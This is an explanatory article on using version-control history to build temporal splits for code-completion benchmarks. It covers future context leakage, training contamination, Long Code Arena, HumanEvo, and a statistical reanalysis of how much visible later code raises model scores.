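# How temporal splits built from version-control history guard code-model benchmarks against data leakage

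## What can leak into a test of a code model, and why does commit history help?

A code model is a language model that writes or edits computer programs. Researchers compare such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the output. In one common kind of task, code completion, benchmark builders cut a line, a function or a whole file out of a working program and ask the model to write the missing piece, called the target. A script may then compare the output with the original text and report exact match, the share of generated lines identical to the original, ignoring leading and trailing spaces. Or it may run the project's own tests on the generated code and report pass@1, the share of tasks on which the model's first attempt passes.

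Completion tasks are easy to make because the answers already exist, but this also exposes them to leakage. Later code that depends on the answer may exist too, and the model's training data may contain copies of the answer. Some benchmark builders therefore divide their material by date or by order of writing, so that the model has access to nothing later than the target. This division is called a temporal split, and the project's version history makes it possible.

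### What a completion model receives

A function in a real project usually calls helpers defined in other files and follows conventions that no single file spells out. Repository-level benchmarks let the model use those other files, since a repository is the full set of files that make up a project. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CARET*, write such a task as $(X_l, X_r, \mathcal{R}, y)$, where $X_l$ is the code before the gap in the current file, $X_r$ is the code after it, $\mathcal{R}$ is the rest of the repository (the repository context) and $y$ is the target.

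A whole repository rarely fits into a prompt, so a search program called a retriever selects the parts that look useful. The simplest retrievers split the other files into chunks and rank them by the words they share with the code around the gap. Others compare numerical representations of meaning, or list the functions and classes that the imported files define. The top-ranked chunks form a context $C$, which goes before $X_l$ in the prompt, and the model continues from the end of $X_l$.

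This definition doesn't restrict when the files in $\mathcal{R}$ were written. The easiest approach is to download a project as it stands today, and Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanEvo*, found that most repository-level benchmarks did this, including the widely used RepoEval. Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024), in *Long Code Arena*, made the same objection to earlier completion benchmarks, because other parts of a project may be newer than the file under test and may use its contents. Wang and colleagues still used RepoEval in their October 2026 experiments, along with CrossCodeEval, which critics say has the same flaw.

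### Commits, parents and snapshots

Most public software projects keep their history in Git, a version-control system. Programmers record each finished piece of work as a commit, which is a set of changes to a repository, linked to the commit or commits before it.

Git stores the state of a project at each commit, which is more useful than the "changes" programmers talk about. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* explains that each commit contains a pointer to a snapshot of all the repository's files as they stood at that commit. It also contains the author's name, a message, and a pointer to the parent commit, which comes directly before it and is therefore the state the author started from. The first commit in a project has no parent, an ordinary commit has one, and a commit that merges separate lines of work has several. Git's official glossary discourages the older word "changeset" because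 Git stores states, not changes.

Restoring an earlier version is therefore easy. The checkout command replaces the files in the working folder with those of an earlier snapshot, so nobody has to work out which lines to undo. To roll back a repository for a benchmark task, the benchmark's builders find the commit that introduced the target, follow its pointer to the parent, and restore the parent's snapshot.

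### A function that is gone from its file but not from the project

Take an invented project, a small program for household expenses, with three commits. On 3 March the author commits `ledger.py`, which contains a function `load(path)` that reads a list of expenses from a file. On 10 March the author adds a second function to `ledger.py`:

```python
def save(entries, path):
    with open(path, "w") as f:
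        json.dump(entries, f)
```

On 2 April the author commits a new file, `backup.py`:

```python
from ledger import load, save

def backup(path):
    entries = load(path)
    save(entries, path + ".bak")
    print(len(entries), "entries written to disk")
```

In May, a researcher downloads the project and turns `save()` into a completion task by deleting its three lines from `ledger.py` and asking the model to fill in the missing code. Every other file stays unchanged. A retriever then adds `backup.py` to the prompt because it is clearly related to `ledger.py`.

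The prompt now gives away much of the answer. The import line shows that `ledger.py` contains a function named `save`, the call shows that it takes the entries and then a file path as arguments, and the printed message shows its purpose. The model only has to write two lines similar to `load()`, which is also in the prompt.

On 10 March the author had none of this help. The file had a function for reading but none for writing, and the next addition might have been `save()`, a `save()` with its arguments in the opposite order, or a function that sums the expenses. Under exact match, `def save(path, entries):` counts as wrong, so a hint about argument order can decide the score by itself.

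This is future context leakage, in which the repository context includes code written after the target. Zheng and colleagues, who coined the term, give an example from the web framework Django, where the target dates from January 2019 but the retriever returned a function from September 2022. The household example is modelled on one in *SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025), which also found that retrievers could return the tests later used to grade the answer, a worse leak than a stray caller.

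Many benchmarks for whole functions already include the function's name, arguments and description in the prompt, so code written later that calls the function leaks less new information. But a call still shows what kind of values go in and how the result is used, and a test may contain the expected output.

A rollback prevents this problem. The commit of 10 March introduced `save()`, and the snapshot of its parent, the commit of 3 March, contains no `backup.py` to retrieve. The rollback also restores code that was in the project when the author wrote the target but has since been deleted. Zheng and colleagues count the absence of such code as a second fault of using the latest version, because the model then lacks help that the author had.

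Some programmers write the test, or other code that calls a function, before the function itself. If they also commit the caller first, a rollback handles this correctly. The parent snapshot then contains the caller, as it should, because the programmer also had it when writing the function.

Position in a file is a poor substitute for this record. RepoCoder, the retrieval method that came with RepoEval, treated everything below the target in the same file as future code. Zheng and colleagues object that this removes context that should be available. People often insert functions in the middle of old files, so the code below a target may be years older than the target. Code in another file may also have been written years after the target.

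### The same function in the training data

Now suppose the expenses project is public, and in June a company collects its files, including `ledger.py` with its `save()` function, to train a code model. Even if a researcher correctly rolls the repository back to 3 March, the model may still reproduce `save()` because it was trained on that code. This is called training contamination, which means that the target, or a near copy of it, is in the model's training data.

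Code can leak into a model's training data even if it is old or little known. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker* why old code is at risk. The people who assemble training data for code models want it to be current, so they collect repository snapshots from close to the end of the collection period. A snapshot contains everything still in the project on that day, including any function that was committed ten years earlier and never removed.

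*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes the difference between the two leaks in general terms, with information about an answer reaching the model either through training or during the run. Each leak needs its own remedy, because cleaning the prompt doesn't remove what a model has already learned in training, and switching to an older model still leaves `backup.py` in the prompt.

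### Two clocks

Future context leakage depends on the order of commits within the project, while training contamination depends on the model's training cutoff, the latest date its training data is said to cover.

Write $c$ for the commit that introduced the target, $t(c)$ for its date, and $T_M$ for the training cutoff of model $M$. A benchmark closes the first leak if it takes $\mathcal{R}$ from the snapshot of the parent of $c$, or from an earlier one. Dates can help against the second leak only if

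$$t(c) > T_M.$$

The first condition depends only on the context, so once a builder has rolled a repository back, the context is free of later commits for every model tested on it. The second condition concerns the model's training data, so it can hold for one model and fail for another. In the expenses project, a model with a cutoff of 1 March cannot have trained on `save()`, but a prompt from the April version of the project would still contain `backup.py`. If the prompt is rolled back but the model has a June cutoff, the context is clean, but the model may have trained on `save()`.

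Even when it holds, the second condition is the weaker of the two. Someone can copy old code from another project and commit it on a new date, and outsiders mostly rely on the model's developer for $T_M$.

A developer may publish more than one cutoff date for a model. Anthropic's *Models overview*, the documentation page for its Claude models, distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, from a "training data cutoff", which covers the broader range of data used. According to *The next generation of Claude Models*, an earlier edition of that documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information through July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025. A function committed in April 2025 falls between the two dates and may well be in the training data, so $T_M$ has to be the later date for a temporal split.

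Because neither condition depends on the other, a benchmark can meet both, one or neither, and there are real examples of all four combinations.

When RepoEval is used to test StarCoder, an open code model, answers can leak through both the context and the training data. The context comes from the latest version of each project, so it can include code written after the target, and Liu, Xu and McAuley (2023), in *RepoBench*, report that RepoEval ended up in StarCoder's training data. To avoid overlap with training data, RepoBench takes its test tasks from repositories created after 9 February 2023, which the paper gives as the cutoff of The Stack, a large public collection of source code for training models. But it does not roll those repositories back, and both Zheng and colleagues and Ma and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that let later code into the context. HumanEvo does restore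 each project to its state before the target, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that its tasks come from code older than 2023, which the models they studied may have trained on.

*Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers the remaining combination. It freezes the database DragonFly as it stood at the start of 1 January 2026 and the web library React as of 18 December 2025, then takes 50 later pull requests (proposals to merge new commits into a project) from each. The model has to name the files that each pull request changed, so the benchmark tests finding the right place in a project, not writing code. One snapshot per project serves all 50 of its tasks, so the context is somewhat staler than what the later contributors had, but nothing in it is newer than the target pull request. The tested models include Claude Opus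 4.6, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of that model's data.

| | Target may be in the training data | Target is later than the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Context may include later code** | Neither leak closed: RepoEval, for StarCoder | Only training contamination addressed: RepoBench, for a model trained on The Stack |
| **Context comes from before the target** | Only future context leakage closed: HumanEvo, for models trained on code from before 2023 | Future context leakage closed and training contamination addressed: the DragonFly and React tasks of Sun and colleagues, for Claude Opus 4.6 |

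A benchmark's column depends on the model being tested, while its row stays fixed. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 on data up to January 2026, so for that model the earliest DragonFly pull requests may already belong one column to the left. For recent models, RepoBench has moved entirely, because its newest test repositories date from the summer of 2023, about two years before the training data of Claude Opus 4.6 ends.

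## How is a benchmark built from commit history?

The easiest temporal split to build cuts each project's history once and tests on whatever came later, as Sun and colleagues did with DragonFly and React. Researchers were already using this design for code completion in 2023. A year later, Long Code Arena replaced the single cut with a separate snapshot for each commit that supplied a target.

### One cut per project

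*Domain Adaptive Code Completion via Language Models and Decoupled Domain Databases* (2023) studies how much a completion model gains from looking up a project's existing code. The dataset has 20 Java projects, ten large and ten small. For each project, the researchers used the Git history to find the commit that created each method (a function that belongs to a class) and sorted the methods by commit date. They picked the commit by which 80% of the methods existed. The snapshot at that commit became the lookup database, and the remaining 20% of the methods became the test set.

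The retrieval technique, kNM-LM, records the places in the database where the model predicted the next token (a word, symbol or fragment of one) wrongly. The model looks up the most similar of these places when it writes new code. On the large projects, this raised the share of tokens that CodeGPT, a small code model, predicted correctly from 54.6% to 69.7%. An ordinary keyword search over the same database raised it to 56.1%. Both gains came from code that was in the project before the tested methods were added.

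The researchers split the data this way to keep later code out of the database, but they concede that the 80% point doesn't always match practice. Because there is only a single cut, the database used for a method from the very end of the history lacks up to a fifth of the project's methods, including some that were available to its author. Leaving out available code is still a safer error than including later code.

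### A snapshot for every commit

Long Code Arena is a set of six benchmarks from JetBrains Research and Delft University of Technology. In its project-level completion task, a model writes the next line of a Python file. In the earlier notation, $X_l$ is everything above that line, $X_r$ is empty, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the snapshot of the parent commit.

Bogomolov and colleagues selected public GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 commits, 10,000 lines of code, ten contributors, ten reported issues and ten stars (users' bookmarks). They required a last commit after 1 June 2023 and one of four permissive licences. They excluded forks, which are copies of other repositories and would duplicate their history. This left 4,343 repositories, which also supplied most of the other five benchmarks. The completion task uses only the Python projects.

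The rest of the procedure fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```python
datapoints = []
for project in python_projects:
    for commit in project.history:
        if commit.date <= "2022-01-01":
            continue
        snapshot = checkout(project, commit.parent)
        for file in commit.new_python_files:
            if 200 <= file.line_count <= 2000:
                datapoints.append((file, commit, snapshot))

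for group in split_by_size_of_snapshot(datapoints):
    group = sample(group, files_per_project=5, projects=75)
    for file, commit, snapshot in group:
        label_each_line(file, commit, snapshot)
    choose_lines_to_score(group)
```

Checking out `commit.parent` prevents future context leakage. The later steps are for choosing which tasks to keep and how to report the scores.

The builders save every code and text file in each parent commit, including documentation and build scripts. They deliberately leave the snapshots unfiltered so that anyone testing a retriever can use whatever was there. Data tables and automatically generated files therefore remain as noise. For images and other non-text files, the builders save only the names.

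Using only newly added files makes the rollback simple. The parent snapshot has no earlier version of the file at that path, so nobody has to work out which lines are older than the target. This restriction also answers an objection that Zheng and colleagues raised against RepoCoder, which hid everything below the target and so could hide older code. In Long Code Arena, the lines below the target entered the file in the same commit as the target, so hiding them removes nothing from the file's earlier history.

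The drawback is that the benchmark leaves out changes to existing files, which make up a large part of everyday programming. In the expenses project, `save()` could not become a target because its author added it to `ledger.py`, which already existed. `backup.py` was new in its commit, so it would be a candidate, but at seven lines it is far below the minimum length.

The date limit of 1 January 2022 concerns training contamination, not the context, and it is less effective now. Bogomolov and colleagues collected the data in December 2023, so every target predates the training cutoffs of recent models, although they expect that later edits replaced some of this code before model developers gathered their training data.

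### From a commit to a scored line

One datapoint is a file from Fuzz Introspector, a tool that shows people which of a program's functions their fuzz tests reach. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash.

One datapoint in the dataset of Bogomolov and colleagues covers `data_loader.py`, a file added to the repository ossf/fuzz-introspector in a commit whose identifier begins with cb07b07f. The same commit added `fuzzer_profile.py` and `project_profile.py`, which became separate datapoints. The record identifies the repository and commit, then includes a snapshot of the parent commit, with a Dockerfile, a README, a build script and the project's other files as they stood before the change. The snapshot contains fewer than 48,000 characters of Python, which puts the datapoint in the smallest of the benchmark's four size groups.

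The record lists the lines to score, numbered from zero. Lines 45, 58, 75, 77 and 141 use names from another file added in the same commit. Lines 149, 159 and 222 use names defined in `data_loader.py` itself, and line 169 contains a function with a very common name. The list also includes a few lines without any such names.

To test line 75 of `data_loader.py`, the evaluation script fills the prompt with files from the snapshot, then adds lines 0 to 74 as the author wrote them. The model generates line 75, and the script scores it by exact match, so one incorrect character fails the line. For line 77, the prompt includes the author's lines 75 and 76 even if the model got line 75 wrong, so one mistake doesn't affect later predictions.

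Line 75 is hard to get right. The *Index* in Fuzz Introspector's later documentation lists the class `FuzzerProfile` in `fuzzer_profile.py`, the class `MergedProjectProfile` in `project_profile.py`, and the function `load_all_profiles()` in `data_loader.py`. The five lines that depend on the same commit probably refer to those two classes, which the snapshot doesn't define. The model can get their names only from earlier lines in `data_loader.py`.

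The first line of `data_loader.py` reads "Copyright 2021", although the benchmark accepts only commits from 2022 onwards. An earlier Fuzz Introspector repository, under the name of the company Ada Logics, contains `fuzz_data_loader.py`, which is also marked 2021 and reads the output of the same tool. So `data_loader.py` may well be a reworked version of older code. Git's record that a path is new doesn't establish that the text is new.

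If the parent snapshot had still contained the old version, a retriever could have found much of the answer there. The author had the old version too, so this would not have been future context leakage, but it would have turned the task into copying. The labels offer a partial check on whether the old version was there. Lines 149, 159 and 222 use functions or classes that `data_loader.py` defines. The labelling rules would have put these lines in a different category if the snapshot had defined the same names, so it apparently didn't.

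### Six kinds of line

Bogomolov and colleagues sort the lines because a single average would hide the effect of repository context. A model can write `return None` without seeing any other file, but to call a function that the project defines elsewhere, it has to see another file or guess correctly.

The lines of `backup.py` can illustrate the categories if one ignores its length:

| Category | What the line contains | Example |
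|---|---|---|
| committed | A function or class from another file created in the same commit | `entries = load(path)`, if `ledger.py` had arrived together with `backup.py` |
| inproject | A function or class from the parent's snapshot | `entries = load(path)`, with `ledger.py` already in the project |
| infile | A function or class that the file itself declares | `backup("march.json")`, further down in `backup.py` |
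| common | A function with a widespread name, such as `main` or `get` | `rates.get("EUR")` |
| non-informative | Under 5 or over 150 characters, or a print, an import, a declaration or a comment | `def backup(path):` |
| random | None of the above | `year = 2026` |

Declarations count as non-informative because the programmer is free to choose the name and the order of the arguments. Exact match can penalize these choices, as in the earlier example, where `def save(path, entries):` lost the point only for its argument order. Long Code Arena still scores such lines, but it reduces the problem somewhat by reporting them separately from the lines that depend on the rest of the project.

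Many lines fit several categories, so the builders give each line only the hardest one that applies, in the order committed, inproject, infile, common. For example, suppose `backup.py` contained the line `save(merge(entries), path)`, with `merge()` declared earlier in the same file and `save()` declared in `ledger.py`. The call to `merge()` fits infile and the call to `save()` fits inproject, so the line counts as inproject.

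The rule makes sense under exact match, where one wrong name makes the whole line count as wrong. A model that has seen `merge()` but not `save()` will probably fail for lack of context. If the line were classed as infile, that failure would lower a score meant to measure what the model can do with the current file alone. The rule also puts any line that needs a definition from the same commit in committed, so the snapshot contains every project definition that the inproject lines need from outside their own file. A retriever could in principle find all of these definitions, which makes inproject the best category for judging retrievers.

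Scoring every line of every file would take too much computation, so the builders sample them. They drop exact duplicates and keep at most five non-informative and five random lines per file. For each of the other categories, they repeatedly remove a random line from whichever file has the most until the average is no more than ten lines per file. Long files full of similar calls therefore lose lines first. The nine lines listed above are all that `data_loader.py` has in those four categories, as none needed trimming.

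### Four sizes of project

The size groups follow from CodeLlama, an open code model from 2023 that reads up to about 16,000 tokens at once. At roughly three characters per token, this comes to 48,000 characters. A small project's Python code therefore fits into the model's window, or nearly so once the current file has taken its share. Each further limit is four times the one before. The counts come from JetBrains Research's *Long Code Arena (Project-level code completion)*, the dataset's description page:

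| Set | Characters of Python in the snapshot | Datapoints | Repositories | Python files in the snapshot (median) | Scored lines | Inproject lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 48,000 | 144 | 46 | 4 | 4,686 | 95 |
| Medium | 48,000 to 192,000 | 224 | 80 | 34 | 8,676 | 2,236 |
| Large | 192,000 to 768,000 | 270 | 75 | 84 | 9,631 | 2,595 |
| Huge | over 768,000 | 296 | 75 | 261 | 9,810 | 2,901 |

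The benchmark's sets contain 934 files and 32,803 scored lines in total. The small set is a poor test of repository context because only 95 of its lines, about 2%, use code from the snapshot. Some of its snapshots contain no Python. All five datapoints from FedML, a machine-learning library, come with the same five context files: two configuration files, a licence, a README and a funding notice. The commits behind them added long Python files to a project that was nearly empty according to its Git history, so rolling back to the state before each commit correctly restored a snapshot that was useless as context.

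The small set also draws its 144 files from only 63 commits, while the huge set draws its 296 files from 252. Files added in the same commit tend to refer to each other, and 30% of the small set's scored lines fall into the committed category, compared with 10% of the huge set's.

### What older neighbouring files contributed

Bogomolov and colleagues published their baselines in 2024, for CodeLlama-7B and two versions of DeepSeek Coder, another open model. All three are small and far weaker than the code models of 2026, so the comparison between prompts with and without repository context is more useful than the absolute scores.

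The simplest prompt contains only the part of the file above the target line. For the other prompts, a program called a context composer chooses files from the snapshot and puts them before that part. The best composer sorts Python files by distance from the current file in the folder tree, places the nearest ones closest to the code the model has to continue, and cuts off whatever exceeds the context window.

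With this context, CodeLlama-7B's exact match on the medium set rose from 0.37 to 0.43 on infile lines, a relative gain of 16%, and from 0.32 to 0.49 on inproject lines, a relative gain of 53%.

| Set | Infile lines | Inproject lines | All lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.35 → 0.37 | 0.16 → 0.27 | 0.35 → 0.37 |
| Medium | 0.37 → 0.43 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.39 → 0.49 |
| Large | 0.36 → 0.46 | 0.29 → 0.44 | 0.35 → 0.47 |
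| Huge | 0.40 → 0.44 | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.39 → 0.45 |

As one would hope, the gains are largest on lines that use definitions from the snapshot. Because the snapshot predates the commit that added the file, none of this help comes from code later built on that file. The largest relative gain, 68% on the inproject lines of the small set, deserves little weight because it amounts to about ten more correct lines out of 95.

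The order of difficulty is less well supported. Without repository context, CodeLlama-7B scored slightly higher on the medium set's committed lines (0.38) than on its infile lines (0.37), and slightly higher on its inproject lines (0.32) than on its common ones (0.31). On the large set with context, committed lines scored highest of the six categories, at 0.55. So "hardest" describes how far away a definition is, and a distant definition doesn't always make a line difficult. Sorting lines by where their names come from is still worthwhile, as the inproject gains show, but the categories don't reliably rank lines by difficulty.

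Bogomolov and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the context on the medium set, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text (1 is the best possible value). The file alone gave 1.849. Adding 12,000 tokens of Python files in no particular order lowered this to 1.677, and sorting them by distance lowered it to 1.601. Putting imported files closest to the target gave 1.666, barely better than no order. Even deleting half of all context lines at random gave 1.670, so a good part of the benefit to CodeLlama seems to have come from the general look of the project's code and from names that recur throughout it.

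A later result suggests that much of the skill in project-level code completion is simply being able to use a long prompt. Sapronov and Glukhov (2025), in *On Pretraining For Project-Level Code Completion*, extended the context window of OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens by training it on another billion tokens of repository code. It then performed about as well on Long Code Arena as competing models, which often use hundreds of billions of tokens for this kind of training. Most of the improvement came from adapting the model to a new setting for encoding token positions. How the repository files were arranged in the training data made little difference.

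### Gaps of several lines

Programmers rarely write a file from top to bottom, and completion tools have to fill gaps with code on both sides. JetBrains extended the design to this case in a 2025 competition with the AI company Mistral. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (Ustalov, Bezzubov and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which covers Python and Kotlin. The organisers went through the full histories of large repositories and kept commits that inserted several lines at a time. This allows targets such as a `save()` function, which must be left out of Long Code Arena. The dataset has 1,764 gaps, 688 in Python and 1,076 in Kotlin, from 1,176 revisions (snapshots at different commits) of 102 repositories.

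Participants didn't touch the models. They wrote programs that selected context from the repository, and the organisers passed the result to three code models, Codestral, Qwen2.5-Coder and JetBrains' own Mellum, and averaged the scores. Exact match is too strict for several lines of code, so they used chrF, which compares short sequences of characters:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of character sequences in the model's output that also occur in the original, and $R$ is the share of the original's character sequences that also occur in the output. A `save()` with its arguments in the wrong order would still get most of the credit.

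Commercial editors often use a programmer's open files as context. Git doesn't record which files were open, so the organisers substituted a list of the other files changed in the same commit. That list comes from the target commit and wouldn't be in a parent snapshot, although an editor would have similar information. It made little difference in the public round for Python, where a baseline that used the list scored 0.517 and one that picked files at random scored 0.513.

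The organisers guarded against cheating in other ways. They divided the data into practice, public and private parts, with no repository in more than one part. For the final ranking they ran the participants' programs on their own machines, on the private part and without an internet connection, so no program could fetch the finished code from GitHub. Nineteen teams entered the public round for Python and eight the one for Kotlin, and six teams went on to the private round. These are the final scores of the top four, next to a baseline that used BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results by shared words:

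| Team | Python | Kotlin | Searched all revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMoreActimel | 0.734 | 0.731 | yes |
| SpareCodeComplete | 0.725 | 0.748 | yes |
| REALISE Lab | 0.644 | 0.659 | not reported |
| WSPR_NCSU | 0.636 | 0.660 | not reported |
| BM25 baseline | 0.610 | 0.634 | not reported |

The last column points to a flaw in the design. The dataset contains about a dozen revisions of each repository on average. Each is a correct snapshot for its own gaps, but a later revision may contain the code missing from an earlier one. In the expenses project, this would be like supplying the 3 March snapshot for the task and including the 2 April one as well. NoMoreActimel and SpareCodeComplete built their search indexes from every revision in the dataset. Ustalov and colleagues acknowledge that the reference code may have leaked to both teams this way, and that this still needs to be investigated.

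The scores are consistent with that suspicion but don't prove it. In Python, the two teams beat the BM25 baseline by 0.124 and 0.115, while the third-placed team beat it by 0.034. Better search could explain part of the difference, since NoMoreActimel used a neural model to compare meanings and SpareCodeComplete used a specialised code search engine. Rerunning both programs with an index limited to the snapshot for each gap would show how much of their lead came from later code.

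## How much do scores rise when a model can see code written later?

The direct way to measure future context leakage is to compare a model's scores on the same tasks with and without the later code. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for seven models and 400 functions in *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation*, the preprint that introduced HumanEvo. The final version appeared in 2025 at ICSE, a major software engineering conference. All seven models scored lower when the projects were rolled back to remove the later code. GPT-4, the strongest of them, fell from 34.5% to 26.5% in Python and from 20.5% to 14.5% in Java.

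### Functions from merged pull requests

HumanEvo consists of 200 Python functions and 200 Java functions. Zheng and colleagues searched the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages of 2023 and the 200 Java projects with the most stars on GitHub, and kept the projects whose tests they could run. They collected 12,039 pull requests from these projects and discarded any that hadn't been merged, added no new function, or had no tests for the new function. About 2,000 remained.

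Next, the researchers split each pull request into its tests and its production code. They ran the project's test suite twice, first with only the new tests added and then with the production code added as well. They kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which shows that the tests exercise the new code. This left 400 pull requests, from which they chose the target functions by hand, skipping constructors and other routine set-up code.

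Unlike Long Code Arena, HumanEvo accepts functions that a pull request added to an existing file, such as `save()`.

The model receives the function's declaration and a description of what it should do, and writes the body. Six experienced programmers rewrote every description in a brief and a detailed version, partly to make it harder for a model to recognise the original text. The completed function is tested with the project's own test suite, so it also fails if it breaks another part of the project. The score is pass@1, averaged over three runs.

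The two settings differ only in whether the context comes from the latest version of the project or from the snapshot just before the target was committed. In the main experiment, the retriever ranks snippets of the project's files by their Jaccard similarity to the description. This similarity is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

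Zheng and colleagues also tried four simple rules in place of the retriever. One supplies only the file the target belongs to. The others add the files it imports, files in the same folder, or files with similar names.

### The scores

These are the results with the retriever, first with the latest version of the project and then with the rolled-back one:

| Model | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 29.0% → 22.0% | 8.5% → 6.0% |
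| CodeLlama-13B | 30.5% → 23.0% | 9.5% → 7.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 31.5% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 10.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 30.0% → 23.0% | 13.0% → 9.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 31.0% → 25.0% | 15.5% → 11.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32.5% → 25.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.5% → 26.5% | 20.5% → 14.5% |

When the model could not see later code, the scores fell by 6 to 8 percentage points in Python and by 2.5 to 6 points in Java, even though the prompt already gave the function's name and arguments.

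The ranking of the models hardly changed. In Java it stayed the same, and in Python the only reversal was between CodeLlama-34B and DeepSeek Coder 33B, which were half a point apart to begin with. The latest version would therefore still have shown which of these models was best, but its scores don't accurately reflect how often a model would succeed in a project that is still being written.

Success rates fell more for functions that depend on more of the project. Zheng and colleagues sorted the target functions into those that use only the language's built-in features and standard library, those that call other functions in the same class, and those that call code outside their class, in the same file or another one. Success rates fell by about 14.0% on average for functions with dependencies inside the class and by about 30.9% for those with dependencies outside it. The labels may not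 be fully reliable, since the published counts for the three Python groups add up to 210, although there are only 200 functions.

In Java, much of the later code that helps a model can be in the file it is completing. When the context was only that file, GPT-4's score fell from 22.0% to 13.5%. The average fall for the seven models was 8.3 points, about twice the 4.1 points with the retriever. In Python the order was reversed, with an average fall of 5.1 points for the target's own file and 7.1 with the retriever.

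### What "10.0% to 61.1%" refers to

The preprint's abstract puts the inflation of scores at between 10.0% and 61.1%, and later work has repeated this. *OpenClassGen* (2025), which introduces a large collection of Python classes, reports that ignoring a project's evolution "inflates LLM performance by 10–61%". But the figures measure a fall, not an inflation. If $L$ is the score with the latest version and $R$ the score with the rolled-back one, then

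$$\text{fall} = \frac{L - R}{L}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{L - R}{R}.$$

The 61.1% comes from DeepSeek Coder 6.7B in Java, with the target's own file and similarly named files as context. The model scored 18.0% with the latest version and 7.0% with the rolled-back one. The 11-point difference is 61.1% of the higher score, but later code raised the realistic score of 7.0% by 157%.

At the other end, CodeLlama-34B scored 30.0% in Python with the latest versions of the current file and the imported files, and 27.0% after the rollback. That is a fall of 10.0% from the first score, or an inflation of 11.1% over the second. The two measures are close when the difference in scores is small and far apart when it is large.

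Both ends of the range come from the experiments with simple rules. The falls with the retriever vary much less, from 19.4% to 31.0%. Relative falls also tend to be larger where scores are low. GPT-4 lost 8 points in Python and 6 in Java, but the relative fall was smaller in Python (23%) than in Java (29%). Points are easier to interpret because each one is two functions out of 200.

### Could the difference be chance?

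Each language has only two hundred tasks, and some of these differences amount to five functions. But each model attempted the same functions in both settings, so the comparison can focus on the functions whose result changed. Functions that a model solved both times or neither time give no information about the effect of later code.

Let $g$ be the number of functions a model solved only with the latest version (gains from later code) and $l$ the number it solved only with the rolled-back version (losses). If later code made no difference, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

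$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(g,\,l)} \binom{g+l}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{g+l} \qquad (g \neq l)$$

GPT-4 in Python gained 15 functions and lost none. With $l = 0$, the sum has one term, so $p = 2/2^{15}$, or about 0.00006. CodeLlama-7B in Java gained 8 and lost 3. The sum then has four terms, $1 + 11 + 55 + 165 = 232$, so $p = 2 \times 232/2^{11}$, or about 0.23. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur by chance in nearly a quarter of such experiments.

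Zheng and colleagues published these counts for every model with the retriever, so the same calculation works for all of them:

| Model | Python: gained, lost | $p$ | Java: gained, lost | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21, 7 | 0.013 | 8, 3 | 0.23 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 19, 4 | 0.003 | 8, 3 | 0.23 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 17, 2 | 0.0007 | 15, 6 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 18, 4 | 0.004 | 15, 7 | 0.13 |
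| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 16, 4 | 0.012 | 13, 5 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16, 2 | 0.001 | 20, 10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 15, 0 | 0.00006 | 16, 4 | 0.012 |

In Python, chance is a poor explanation for the score increase in any of the seven models. In Java, only GPT-4's p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The models solved so few Java functions that there was little to compare, so the effect may still exist there. But each model's Java result with the retriever is weak evidence on its own.

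The score was lower after the rollback in all 70 comparisons (two languages, seven models and five ways of choosing context). That is reassuring, but the comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same 400 functions. A few functions for which later code is especially helpful could raise the scores of all seven models together.

The paired counts don't cover the experiments with simple rules, but the scores alone set limits on $p$. In the 61.1% case, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B solved 36 functions with the latest version and 14 after the rollback. Even in the least favourable case, where no function was solved both times, $p$ would be about 0.003. This is the largest of the 70 falls, so luck probably contributed to its size. In the 10.0% case, CodeLlama-34B solved 60 functions with the latest version and 54 after the rollback. At best, six functions were solved only with the latest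 version and none only after the rollback, which gives $p$ = 0.03. If the counts were seven and one, $p$ would be 0.07. The upper end of the 10.0% to 61.1% range is therefore much better supported than the lower end.

The scores are supposed to be averages over three runs, but all 140 correspond to a whole number of functions out of 200, which would be unlikely for averages. GPT-4's paired counts in Python also add up to 68 functions with the latest version, or 34.0%, while its published score is 34.5%. The counts were probably rounded or came from a single run, but a difference of one function wouldn't change the conclusion.

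### Newer models

The seven models date from around 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on current ones. Sun and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-6.1-Sol, but only on the frozen snapshots, so their results don't show how scores change when later code is visible. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Ma and colleagues on a different benchmark. Making later code visible raised pass@1 from 27.9% to 30.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.0% to 34.3% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, both open models from 2025.

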